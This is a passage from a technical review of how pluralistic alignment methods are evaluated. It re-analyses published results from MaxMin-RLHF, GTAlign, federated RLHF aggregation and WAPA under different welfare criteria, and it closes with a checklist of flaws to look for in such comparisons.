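MaxMin-RLHF has the highest minimum in every dataset, as expected from its objective. Its largest leads are over baselines trained on unbalanced data, whereas MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group. The 1:1 baseline is therefore the fairest comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF leads it on the minimum by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With only 50 test prompts, leads of this size could easily be noise. Findings by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF would also have done worse if trained on unbalanced data.

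GPT-4 judged the answers and also supplied the preferences that every trained policy in the table learned from. Any quirk of GPT-4 therefore probably raised all the trained policies' win rates over the original model and had less effect on the differences between them. The bigger weakness is that no human user confirmed the results.

### What matched evaluation is good for

A method designed to protect the worst-served group should be tested on that group. If developers reported only the average, nobody would know whether the method had protected it. This is a good defence of matched evaluation because the method can fail the test, as MaxMin-RLHF did when the minority was small. A failure is also more informative than a success, since it means that something went wrong in the training, the learned rewards or the generalization to new data.

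The defence supports the claim that this method is a better choice than its rivals if an evaluator has already decided to judge methods by their lowest group score. It doesn't support the claim that the method is better for a diverse population, because that also depends on whether the lowest group score is the right criterion. Authors can conflate the two claims by calling this score "fairness" or "alignment with diverse preferences" and then reporting an improvement in it.

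### Checking each baseline on its own objective

To help separate differences in values from differences in training, an evaluator can score every method on every method's objective and check whether each method scores highest on its own. In the three-group example they all do, so an evaluator who prefers one of them is expressing a view about the criteria.

If a baseline scores worse than the new method on the baseline's own training objective, its training didn't maximise that objective, and at least part of its deficit on other criteria may have the same cause. Better optimisation or more data might close the gap without changing the baseline's objective, so the evaluator shouldn't present the new method's lead as the benefit of a fairer objective.

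*Beyond Compromise* (2026), which introduces a method for balancing several objectives at once, reports that baselines trained for a single objective scored highest on that objective but poorly on the others. The new method's advantage therefore depends on how much one values balance.

The single-reward baselines in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments appear to do poorly even on their own objective, the Borda score. A reasonable stand-in for that score is the average win rate against the original model, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data. On this measure MaxMin-RLHF beats the baselines in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.7 and 5.1 points. Even against the 1 : 1 baselines, it leads by 4.8, 1.4 and 2.4 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because each dataset has only one set of results for MaxMin-RLHF, and the smaller gaps are well within the noise. Still, the results give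 no sign that the baselines achieved a higher average by satisfying the minority less. A single reward model may have been a poor guide for training when the two groups' votes conflicted.

The diagnostic has to use each baseline's real objective. An evaluator who assumed that ordinary reward learning maximises average satisfaction would wrongly conclude that it fails in the F, G and H example, where it chooses G, the option with the highest Borda count. A baseline that passes can still be far from the best possible score on its own objective, because passing only means that it scored better than the other methods tested, which may be weak.

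### A parallel from forecasting

Forecasters have a well-studied version of the same problem. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile asset price and three people who forecast it daily. The *statistician* knows the process behind the price and forecasts its true mean. The *optimist* always says 5, and the *pessimist* always says 0.05. The table gives their average errors on four common measures. Lower is better, and the best of the three is in bold.

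| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | **14,000** | 19.24 |
| Statistician told the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician understands the price far better than the other two but wins on only one of the four measures. The statistician forecast the mean, which minimizes expected squared error. To minimize expected absolute error, the forecast would have to be the median, which here is less than half the mean. When the statistician can adapt the forecast to the measure, neither rival does better on any of the four.

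Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either tell forecasters the measure in advance or name the target, such as the mean or the median, and use a measure that suits it. If a competition uses measures with different targets, entrants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each. Similarly, a baseline trained for the Borda score may lose when judged by the minimum because it was trained for a different objective.

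Announcing the scoring measure makes a forecasting contest fair, and the decision the user faces often determines whether a mean or a median is more useful. Announcing a welfare criterion likewise makes a comparison of alignment methods fair, but people with conflicting values may still reject the criterion.

Even evaluators who agree on a target can rank methods differently. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by Andrew Patton that two measures suited to the same target can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Worst-group loss and worst-group accuracy can disagree about alignment methods in a similar way. Both concern the worst-served group, but a method that orders more pairs correctly can still have the higher loss if it is very confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

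## Two published comparisons checked against other criteria

Many papers report enough scores for a reader to apply a different criterion without running new experiments. The two studies below trained small language models and scored them partly by the same rules used to train them. In the first, the winning method keeps most of its lead under other criteria, though some of that lead comes from points for using a reasoning format. In the second, the method meant to protect badly served countries often doesn't raise the lowest score, and in some runs it was probably the same as plain averaging.

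### A user and a model instead of a population

*GTAlign* trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the language model's "welfare". The objective therefore covers one generic user and one model, not a population with conflicting values. The researchers defined both scores as weighted sums.

| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
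|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable response length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | none |
| Correct reasoning format | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff matrix | none | 0.2 |

The payoff matrix is a small table the model writes before it answers. In it, the model estimates how well a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with a follow-up question would suit the user and the model itself.

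U doesn't distinguish a religious user from a secular one, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the method serves both. The two parties also have little to disagree about, since answer quality is the largest component for each, so different criteria should mostly give the same results.

The study compared four rewards: U alone, L alone, the average of the two, and their geometric mean. It tested the resulting models on mathematics problems (Math), writing requests (Medium), ambiguous factual questions (Ambig-QA), and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests (WildGuard). The geometric reward had the highest "social welfare" on all four datasets, averaging 7.2% above the best alternative. But social welfare is defined as the geometric mean, so this is a matched evaluation, in which the geometric reward is scored by the same criterion it optimizes.

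### The scores under the average and the minimum

The paper also reports U and L separately, which is enough to calculate the other two criteria. Each cell below gives the average of U and L, followed by the lower of the two.

| Training reward | Math | Medium | Ambig-QA | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User welfare | 0.449 / 0.378 | 0.568 / **0.472** | 0.618 / 0.500 | 0.597 / 0.442 |
| Model welfare | 0.473 / 0.303 | 0.550 / 0.261 | 0.719 / 0.561 | 0.651 / 0.531 |
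| Average of both | 0.459 / 0.292 | 0.589 / 0.397 | 0.708 / 0.618 | 0.712 / 0.620 |
| Geometric mean | **0.514** / **0.417** | **0.609** / 0.465 | **0.736** / **0.656** | **0.723** / **0.622** |

The geometric reward still leads in seven of the eight comparisons, though its lead on the WildGuard minimum is effectively a tie. It loses only on the Medium minimum, where it scores 0.465 and training on user welfare scores 0.472. Its mean lead over the best rival is 7.2% under the matched criterion, 4.0% on the average and 3.8% on the minimum. The matched criterion therefore makes its advantage look almost twice as large.

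In every dataset, the model trained to maximize the average scores lower on that average than the geometric model does. On Math and Ambig-QA, it also scores lower than the model trained on model welfare alone. Such poor results on its own objective suggest a problem with training rather than a difference in values. On Math, for example, its outputs were about two and a half times as long as the geometric model's, and it solved 42% of the problems compared with the geometric model's 50%, which is worse for both parties.

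These results give no reason to stop judging methods by the average. If anything, they suggest that the product of the scores may be a better training signal even for someone who cares only about the average. The reason is unclear, and with one set of results per reward, the advantage could be luck.

### Minimums of averages and averages of minimums

The minimums in the table come from scores already averaged over questions. Taking the minimum on each question and then averaging could give a lower result. The table's averages don't show how much lower, so they aren't enough to determine which reward would score highest that way.

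The paper's social welfare scores appear to be averages of per-question geometric means. For all six models on all four datasets, the printed score is lower than the geometric mean of the printed averages. On WildGuard, for instance, the model trained on user welfare has a printed score of 0.550, while the geometric mean of its printed averages, 0.751 and 0.442, is 0.576.

*GTAlign* includes one question-by-question comparison, which counts how often one model's answer is at least as good as another's for both parties and better for at least one. The geometric reward has the higher count against every rival on every dataset. This would be strong evidence because the count doesn't depend on the aggregation rule.

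The WildGuard counts are hard to reconcile with the averages. The geometric model is reportedly at least as good for the user as the model trained on user welfare on 252 of 298 questions, yet its average user welfare is 0.129 lower. For both to be true, the other model would have to lead by about 0.84 on average on the remaining 46 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring rule for WildGuard is also unclear. In the description of the reward, a response to a harmful request scores 1 for a safe redirection and 0.5 for a plain refusal, but the printed instructions to the judge model reverse these scores. The counts for Math and Medium cover 337 and 227 questions, but the stated split would leave only 200 and 100 for testing.

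### How much of the lead comes from format

A model trained only on user welfare gets no reward for reasoning format or payoff-matrix quality. It follows the required format in only 8% to 20% of its responses, compared with 98% to 100% for the geometric model, and this lowers its model welfare by up to 0.18 points.

To see how much the format points matter, an evaluator can subtract them from model welfare, rescale the other three components so their weights add up to 1, and average the result with user welfare. This assumes the format component equals the format score the paper reports separately.

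| Dataset | Geometric reward, as printed | User reward, as printed | Geometric reward, without format | User reward, without format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | **0.514** | 0.449 | 0.467 | **0.490** |
| Medium | **0.609** | 0.568 | 0.578 | **0.626** |
| Ambig-QA | **0.736** | 0.618 | **0.713** | 0.671 |
| WildGuard | **0.723** | 0.597 | **0.701** | 0.642 |

Without the format points, training on user welfare wins on Math and Medium, including on the geometric mean of the adjusted averages (0.477 to 0.465 on Math and 0.607 to 0.567 on Medium). The winners on the minimum don't change, mainly because user welfare is usually the lower score. Removing the payoff-matrix component as well would probably help the user-trained model further, since a judge also rated its reasoning about the matrix lower.

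Developers may have good reasons to want the format. *GTAlign* uses it to change the model's behaviour without retraining, by editing the payoff matrix before the model answers. A provider that wants this feature can reasonably reward the format, but should report that reward separately from how well the assistant serves people.

Training also involves a rule other than the geometric mean. Under the printed prompt, the model should choose the action with the highest sum of the two payoffs, but the reward multiplies them. For the supervised examples, the researchers generated nine responses to each question and kept the one with the highest geometric mean.

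### Evidence from people and from answer quality

The human study can't show which reward works best, because it left out the three rival reward designs. Three annotators rated answers to 20 questions from each dataset on a five-point scale. The original model averaged 3.46, the model after supervised fine-tuning 3.73, and the geometric model 4.15. The annotators preferred the fully trained model to its starting points, but training with any of the other rewards might have achieved the same.

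Ratings correlated strongly with social welfare (0.77). But for these three models, the arithmetic mean of U and L is within 0.025 of the reported social welfare score on every dataset, so the mean would probably correlate with ratings about as well.

Answer quality is better evidence for the method. Of the four rewards, the geometric one produced the best answers on all four datasets and on two of three further datasets that the researchers hadn't used for training. Answer quality is part of both U and L, so it isn't independent of the objective, but it includes no format points or aggregation rule. *GTAlign* therefore makes a reasonable case that its reward trains a better small assistant.

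The paper's argument for the geometric mean as a criterion is weaker. It requires only that welfare be zero when either side gets nothing, that the formula treat both sides alike, and that welfare rise when one side gains and the other doesn't lose. The harmonic mean also meets the first condition, and it meets the other two when scores are positive, so the argument doesn't single out the geometric mean.

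### Combining the opinions of many countries

The second study is closer to pluralistic alignment, because one model has to serve groups that disagree. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Gemma-2B-it on questions from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys. The model either estimated how popular each answer would be or ranked the answers. Training was federated, so each country sent the central server only a reward for each output.

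The rewards measure how closely the output matches a country's opinions, as estimated by a small prediction model. They don't measure whether anyone in that country would like the model's answers to ordinary questions. The server combined the rewards by their minimum, maximum or average, or with a new adaptive method:

1. Keep a record of each country's past rewards.
2. Give more weight to countries with a worse record. A country whose record is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight.
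3. Combine the rewards with a formula that, when there are many countries, behaves much like a weighted average.
4. If a *fairness index* is 0.9 or higher, ignore the weights and take the plain average.

Srewa and colleagues also used the training rewards as alignment scores. This favours all four rules over the supervised baseline, which learned from a different target, but it doesn't seriously bias the comparison among the four, because they all trained on the same rewards. They reported several measures for each trained model (six for predicting popularity and three for ranking), so readers can also see results on measures that the model did not train on.

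### What the fairness index measures

For each question, the index compares how much the countries' rewards vary with how high they are:

index = 1 / (1 + CoV²), where CoV = standard deviation / mean

The researchers then average it over questions. If two countries score 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the index is 0.61. If both score 0.1, the index is 1. Like other measures of equality, the index does not reflect how well anyone does.

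For example, one of the study's rewards gives a point only when the model ranks every answer exactly as a country would. After the model was trained on this reward to predict popularity, all four aggregation rules had an index of 1.00 on that measure, although only about 28% of the rankings were right.

The supervised baselines even rank in the wrong order by the index. The table shows their scores on the same exact-match measure.

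| Supervised baseline | Fairness index | Average country | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting popularity | **0.97** | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Ranking answers | 0.83 | **0.31** | **0.27** |

The index is also insensitive to a few badly served groups. If a share s of countries gets nothing on every question and the rest all get the same reward, the index is 1 − s. If a tenth of the countries got nothing, the index would still be 0.9, which is high enough to turn off the adaptive weights meant to help them.

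### When the adaptive method is just an average

The index determines when the adaptive method acts and is also one of the study's main results. Training doesn't maximise it directly, so this is less circular than *GTAlign*'s comparison. The threshold of 0.9 is a bigger problem, because the supervised model was already above it before reinforcement learning began, with an index of 0.98 on the Wasserstein measure (the distance between two distributions) and 0.97 on cosine similarity. In runs with those rewards, the adaptive method would have started as a plain average and might never have changed.

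The Kendall scores, which measure how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, fit this explanation. With the cosine reward, adaptive and average aggregation both have an average score of 0.28 and a worst-country score of 0.19, while minimum aggregation scores 0.34 and 0.21. With the Wasserstein reward, adaptive and average aggregation again have the same worst-country score, 0.21. Yet Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive method with one of these two rewards as the default for predicting popularity, which in practice may amount to taking the average.

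### Minimum aggregation and the lowest score

In three cases where training and evaluation used the same measure, minimum aggregation never had the outright best score for the worst-served country. One might expect it to have the best score if training worked perfectly.

| Task and measure | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting popularity, Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
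| Predicting popularity, Kendall | 0.34 | 0.37 | **0.38** | 0.37 |
| Ranking, Borda | 0.45 | 0.44 | **0.47** | 0.45 |

The Borda score here gives credit for putting answers in the right positions, especially the top ones. Minimum aggregation did better on some measures it wasn't trained on. In the popularity task, it had the highest worst-country Kendall score after training on the cosine, KL-divergence or Borda reward.

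Poor training could explain the losses, but so could the order of averaging. During training, the server takes the lowest reward on each question, which may come from a different country each time, and minimum aggregation maximises the average of these rewards. A worst-country score is instead the lowest country average over all questions. A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other even if nothing went wrong in training.

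As printed, the Wasserstein and KL rewards are distances, so a lower number means a better match. "Minimum" aggregation applied to these formulas would select the best-served country. The researchers presumably reversed the sign somewhere, since training brought the model closer to the countries' opinions, but anyone repeating the study would need to know where.

The text and the table also disagree about which method does best for the worst-served country. The text says that the adaptive method has the highest minimum Borda score, about 0.61, after training on the Borda reward in the ranking task. In the table, 0.61 is the method's average score, and its minimum is 0.45, below the 0.47 for average aggregation. The same mistake occurs with the exact-match reward, where the text gives a minimum of 0.53 but the table gives 0.42, compared with 0.44 for average aggregation.

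In the first of these cases, the adaptive method had the highest average Borda score (0.61 against 0.58 for average aggregation) and the highest index (0.95 against 0.92). An evaluator who cares about the average could reasonably choose it there, although its purpose was to help countries that were falling behind.

The study provides better evidence about the choice of reward, which is how it measured each country's satisfaction. When the models predicted popularity, training on a measure of distance or similarity between distributions gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.03 to 0.06, while training on a ranking measure gave 0.06 to 0.10. For any one reward, changing the aggregation rule, which combines the countries' scores, changed the distance by no more than 0.02. In this experiment, the choice of reward mattered more than the aggregation rule.

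### The follow-up study

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) fixed several of these problems. They redefined the rewards so that higher is always better, tested the models on held-out questions, and raised the threshold for plain averaging from 0.9 to 0.99. They also added two base models and a second dataset, which divides people in the United States into demographic groups.

The new version does much better on the minimum. When predicting opinions across countries, it had the highest worst-country score for all three base models. In the ranking task, it beat the other two aggregation rules on the minimum in four of six comparisons, and minimum aggregation won the remaining two comparisons. Its largest improvement over average aggregation was 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461.

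Some of that advantage probably comes from training. Average aggregation is meant to maximise the average score, but its average was lower than the adaptive method's in all three cross-country prediction tests and in five of the six ranking tests. The clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B, where average aggregation finished with an average score of 0.726, slightly below the model's 0.730 before this stage of training. Because that run failed to raise the average, it is weak evidence about whether the average is a good goal.

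The result also depends on how the researchers measured agreement. The cross-country models for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained on Jensen–Shannon similarity, another measure of how closely two distributions match. The table gives their worst-country scores on that measure and two others.

| Base model and measure | Adaptive | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Jensen–Shannon | **0.843** | 0.808 | 0.812 |
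| Gemma, Wasserstein | **0.898** | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Gemma, cosine | **0.891** | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| Llama, Jensen–Shannon | **0.834** | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Llama, Wasserstein | **0.888** | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| Llama, cosine | 0.885 | **0.886** | 0.883 |

The lead also holds on the Wasserstein measure, which the models did not train on, so it doesn't come only from fitting the training reward. However, it almost disappears on cosine similarity.

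The fairness index remains a poor guide to which country does worst. Srewa and colleagues calculate it within each question, so it doesn't show whether the same country does badly every time. For Gemma on the cross-country data, the untrained model had an index of 0.939, and its worst country scored 0.010 below the average. Minimum aggregation raised the index to almost 1 but widened that gap to 0.026. It also raised the worst country's score from 0.672 to 0.808, an improvement that neither the index nor the gap shows.

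## Designing a comparison that is fair to every method

*GTAlign* awarded points for a format that some of its models had never learned, and baselines in both that study and the federated one scored poorly even on their own objectives. An evaluator can avoid most such problems by settling the design before training starts:

1. Write down the criteria, the groups, their weights and the test prompts.
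2. Give every baseline the same aggregation rule and weights as the new method, if it can use them.
3. Tune every method with the same budget, separately for each criterion, on data kept apart from the test.
4. Score the finished policies on new prompts and new people, with a judge that took no part in training.
5. Publish every group's score for every method, along with the group sizes.

### Fixing the test and matching the baselines

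An evaluator who picks the test tasks after seeing results can favour a method as easily as one who picks the criterion. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on simulated control tasks and Atari games, then drew random sets from their 57 control datasets. The overall winner did not come first in about 25% of draws of 10 datasets and about 15% of draws of 20. They also searched through the draws and found, for each of three algorithms, a set of 10 to 12 datasets that put it clearly first. An evaluator testing a chatbot has the same freedom when choosing the topics of the test prompts.

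Baselines should use the same welfare rule and weights as the new method where possible. If a new method counts a minority double, its baseline counts everyone once, and the new method serves the minority better, the double weight could be the whole reason. Giving the baseline the same weights removes that explanation. Most methods that keep a separate score for each person can take a new rule or new weights. A method that learns from anonymous votes can't, because there is no record of who cast which vote. The evaluator should then run it unchanged and say that the result reflects both the rule and the rest of the method.

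### Tuning each method equally

Poor tuning can reverse a ranking. On 49 datasets, Omi and colleagues found that the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ once they tuned both instead of using settings based on the original papers. Most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings, which they suggest as a practical budget. In the control tasks, the ranking took longer to settle than the scores did. Changing the settings also caused more variation than changing the random seed in 92% of the algorithm–dataset pairs, so extra seeds can't make up for a badly tuned baseline.

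Tuning for only one criterion favours the methods that suit it. At every group size, Mohamed and colleagues picked a learner that sees the other agents' rewards when they selected by total return, but one of their own learners, which estimate those rewards, when they selected by Nash welfare. If they had reported only one of these selections, the same type of learner would have won every time.

The budget must also apply in the same way to every method. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares tools that automate machine learning. Two of them treated the time budget as a strict limit, while the researchers' own tool checked it only within its search loop. Reporting the time each tool actually used is enough to show the difference.

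Settings chosen by their test scores look better than they are, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 50 settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 4.5 points better than it is. A baseline run with only one setting is not inflated this way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse, and tests whether conclusions about the benefit of tuning depend on how researchers report the tuned score. The simplest protection is to choose settings on one set of data and report scores on another.

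### New people, a separate judge and the full profile

The test needs new people as well as new prompts, because most of a chatbot's users won't have given any feedback. Ideally, the people whose preferences are being evaluated judge the answers themselves. If a language model has to judge instead, it should come from a different family than the models that supplied the training data, and the evaluator should first check its judgments against people's judgments.

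If an evaluation reports every group's scores and size, readers can apply a criterion that the evaluator didn't choose. Summary measures from other fields can hide how badly some people are served. Omi and colleagues report an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. This suits a summary of many tasks, but applied to people it would discard the worst-served quarter.

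### A table of objectives and criteria

To compare methods under several criteria, an evaluator can make a table with a row for each training objective and a column for each evaluation criterion. In this invented example, the population has two groups of equal size. The percentages show each score as a share of the best achievable score for that criterion, which is 0.75 for the average, 0.72 for Nash welfare and 0.65 for the minimum.

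| Trained for | Group scores | Average | Nash welfare | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.65 (87%) | 0.60 (83%) | 0.40 (62%) |
| Nash welfare | 0.80, 0.60 | **0.70 (93%)** | **0.69 (96%)** | 0.60 (92%) |
| Worst group | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.63 (84%) | 0.63 (87%) | **0.62 (95%)** |

The evaluator should first compare the policies within each column. The policy trained for the average does not score highest on the average so, as with the weak baselines described earlier, its low scores on the other criteria are little evidence of whether the average is a good goal. The other two policies each score highest on the criterion they were trained for. Training for the worst group instead of Nash welfare raises the minimum by 0.02 and lowers the average by 0.07, and readers can decide whether that is worthwhile.

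Comparing raw scores across a row is misleading, because a policy's minimum can never exceed its Nash welfare, which can never exceed its average. The percentages show that the policy trained for the worst group comes close to the best possible score only on the minimum, even though its raw scores on the three criteria are nearly the same (0.63, 0.63 and 0.62).

Every baseline's real objective needs a column, including the Borda score for ordinary reward learning.

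Mascioli, Goyal and Chakraborty (2026) published a small table of this kind in *FAIRFORMER* for a different problem, allocating items that can't be split. They trained a neural network to maximise Nash welfare and used a solver to find the best possible score for each test problem.

| Method | Nash welfare (% of best) | Total value (% of best) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained for Nash welfare | **96.8** | **95.8** |
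| Highest total value, then repair | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| People take turns choosing | 93.7 | 92.3 |

The network scores highest on total value, which it wasn't trained for, partly because of the repair step. This step moves items between people until nobody would envy another person's share if one item were removed from it. Applying the same repair to the network and the total-value baseline is fair, but the baseline then no longer maximises total value. Without repair, the baseline would score 100% on total value, but with 10 people, 20 items and random values, it would leave somebody with nothing about 79% of the time, which makes Nash welfare zero.

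The division with the highest Nash welfare always meets the envy condition, but the one with the highest total value usually doesn't. A repaired method can therefore reach 100% in the Nash column but usually not in the total value column.

### When the best score is unknown

To normalise a score, an evaluator divides it by the highest that any available policy could achieve on the same criterion:

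normalised score = W(policy) / highest W of any available policy

For language models, the highest achievable score on a criterion is usually unknown. Kim and colleagues instead use the score their training algorithm reaches when it optimizes for that criterion. If the choice is limited to a few finished policies, they score every policy and take the highest score. The evaluator should call this score the "best found", because a weak search can set it too low and make every method look better. In the example above, the best scores found are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.62, so the policy trained for Nash welfare would reach 100%, 100% and 97% of them.

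An upper limit on the criterion's value shows how far off these figures could be. To compute it, the evaluator can train a separate policy for each group, record the highest satisfaction each group gets, and apply the criterion to those scores. No shared policy can score higher, because every criterion in the table rises or stays the same when a group's score rises. If the two groups could get 1.00 and 0.70 on their own, no shared policy could have a minimum above 0.70, so the Nash-trained policy's minimum of 0.60 would be between 86% and 97% of the best possible. If the separate training doesn't find the best policy for each group, the upper limit is only an estimate.

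Division also assumes a meaningful zero. If everyone's scores went up by 10, all the percentages would be close to 100. Measuring progress from a starting model avoids this:

share of gap recovered = (method − start) / (reference − start)

If the starting model's average is 0.60, the three policies recover 33%, 67% and 20% of the gap to the best average, 0.75. They look much more alike when scored as percentages of the best average, at 87%, 93% and 84%.

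*GT-HarmBench* normalises differently, by counting how often a model's choices lead to the best outcome under each criterion. The results are easy to compare across criteria, but an outcome just short of the best counts the same as the worst one.

### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

A study from October 2026, *Who Should We Listen to More?*, follows much of this procedure. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), is for developers who have many pairs of answers to label but can afford human labels for only 20% of them. A small language model guesses the remaining labels. WAPA decides which comparisons to send to people, by estimating the squared error of each guess:

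estimated error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers a given answer, and q is the average probability from three other models. WAPA gives more weight to people with priority and to those whose labels are least accurate so far, then picks the comparison with the largest welfare gain and repeats.

The main experiments use four collections, named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, each with 67 to 77 synthetic personas. They use the dataset's model-generated preferences in place of human labels. A persona's score is 100% minus the average squared error in predicting that persona's choices.

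The researchers tested two welfare settings. The first maximises the plain average. The second gives double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of personas, the *target group*, and uses a power of −5 to favour personas with low scores. The formula adds 0.5 to every score before applying the power, which makes the second setting less egalitarian. With the addition, a persona at 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as one at 0.90, compared with 2.5 times without it.

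Two baselines received the same welfare weights. *Entropy* picks the comparisons the small model is least certain about, and *Reference Disagreement* picks those the other three models disagree on most. Random selection and two published methods, APL and BAL-PM, did not use the weights. An *oracle* with access to every true label showed the highest welfare any selection could reach. The table gives label quality for the Africa collection under the target-group setting.

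| Selection method | Mean | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| Random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| Entropy | 86.77 | 82.09 | 87.29 |
| BAL-PM | 87.02 | 83.36 | 86.44 |
| Reference Disagreement | 87.35 | 83.22 | 90.95 |
| WAPA | **90.24** | **87.11** | **94.43** |
| Oracle | 96.72 | 95.13 | 99.61 |

WAPA recovers 56% of the gap between the starting point with no true labels and the oracle, while Random recovers 25%. The two methods look more similar when their means are expressed as a percentage of the oracle's, at 93% for WAPA and 88% for Random.

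Each oracle sets an upper bound only for the welfare formula it maximises. On survey answers from the American Midwest, the oracle for the plain average scored 44.24 for the lowest tenth, while the oracle for the other setting scored 59.79. WAPA scored 40.62 under that other setting, which is 92% of the first oracle's score and 68% of the second's.

### What happened after training

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each set of labels, using the same training recipe for every run and tuning it for none of the methods. The table shows how well the trained policies predicted the choices of new personas in the Africa collection, again under the target-group setting. The target group here is the new personas whose descriptions most resemble those of the original group.

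| Training labels | Mean | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guessed | 83.05 | 78.70 | 85.31 |
| Random | 83.68 | 79.78 | 85.82 |
| Entropy | 83.81 | 79.47 | 85.82 |
| BAL-PM | 84.07 | 80.28 | 85.99 |
| WAPA | **84.48** | **80.98** | **86.52** |
| All true | 84.78 | 81.29 | 86.48 |

Across all four collections, for both familiar and new personas, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in the mean between all guessed and all true labels, while BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%. These shares depend heavily on the base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers tested on two collections, WAPA gained more points than with Qwen (1.8 to 2.1, compared with 1.1 to 1.4). But it recovered only 28% to 33% of the gap, because true labels helped Llama much more.

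The welfare settings made little difference to the policies. The researchers trained policies under four settings for the Africa and North America collections and tested them on new prompts for familiar personas. None of the three scores varied by more than 0.13 points between settings, while WAPA led Random and matched Entropy by at least 0.37 points, and BAL-PM by at least 0.24 in those collections. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from finding the labels that the small model got wrong, under all four settings.

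Better labels for a group didn't guarantee that the trained policy served the group better. With the power at 1, doubling the target group's weight raised the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 points. In the two collections where the researchers trained policies both ways, the group's final score fell by about 0.1.

The study also included a small blinded test of written answers, in which 13 raters gave 128 rankings of four answers across 96 cases. WAPA had an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for training on all true labels, 2.65 for Entropy and 2.75 for Random. But in the 20 cases with several raters, they agreed on only 48% of pairs, about what chance would produce. The researchers had also chosen some cases partly because the answers differed. All the policies used the plain-average setting, so the test did not measure the effect of the other weights.

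AI judges gave different results. DeepSeek ranked Random first on the same 96 cases, and in 42 of them it changed its choice of best answer when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. An evaluator who relied on DeepSeek alone would have reached a different conclusion about WAPA.

### What still matches in the WAPA study

WAPA selects labels by estimated squared error, and the evaluation also scores them by squared error. On this measure, WAPA's mean label quality was 2.9 to 3.2 points above the strongest baseline's. When the researchers counted only whether each label was right, the lead fell to between 0.3 and 0.9 points. The trained policies had a larger lead on this check, at 0.5 to 1.3 points in mean accuracy.

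The training and test preferences also come from the same synthetic dataset. Testing on new personas shows that the method works beyond the personas it trained on, but not that it works for real people. If the model that generated the preferences had a quirk, every test persona could share it.

Methods with equal label budgets also differed in the computation and information they used. WAPA needed predictions from the three other models, which took about 510 million tokens for the persona experiments, while Entropy used only the small model. The researchers acknowledge the difference in computation. Their appendix shows that the extra predictions are useful on their own. In the Africa collection, using them for every label, with no true labels, gave a mean of 85.27, almost as good as the 85.53 from using true labels for a random 20% and the small model's guesses for the rest.

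A fairer test would let every method fill in the missing labels from whichever source suits it best. The appendix has enough data to do this for WAPA, Random, Entropy and Reference Disagreement. With labels filled in this way, WAPA's lead in the mean under the plain-average setting shrinks from about 3 points to between 0.6 and 1.1. For the lowest tenth, its lead of 3 to 5 points disappears in three of the four collections. These figures measure label quality, and the study doesn't report policies trained on these labels.

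### Faults to look for in a published comparison

None of the signs below proves that a result is wrong, but each is a reason to look for the missing control.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Criterion chosen after the results | The paper reports one combined score and no group scores, or the headline criterion changes between experiments |
| Test tasks chosen to suit a method | The paper uses part of a standard benchmark and doesn't explain why |
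| Baseline without the same weights | Only the new method knows which group has priority |
| Badly trained baseline | The baseline loses on its own objective or barely improves on its starting model |
| Unequal tuning | The paper describes a search for the new method but takes the baseline's settings from earlier work |
| Settings chosen on the test data | The paper mentions no separate data for choosing settings |
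| Shared judge | The same model, or one from its family, supplied the training preferences and marked the answers |
| Shared per-person score | The lead shrinks sharply when accuracy or human ratings replace the score used in training |
| Wrong "best possible" score | Percentages exceed 100, or one reference policy serves as the ceiling for several criteria |
| Hidden resources | Label budgets are equal, but one method also uses predictions from other models |
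| No new people | Everyone in the test also supplied training data |

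## Sampling error in average, worst-group and Nash scores

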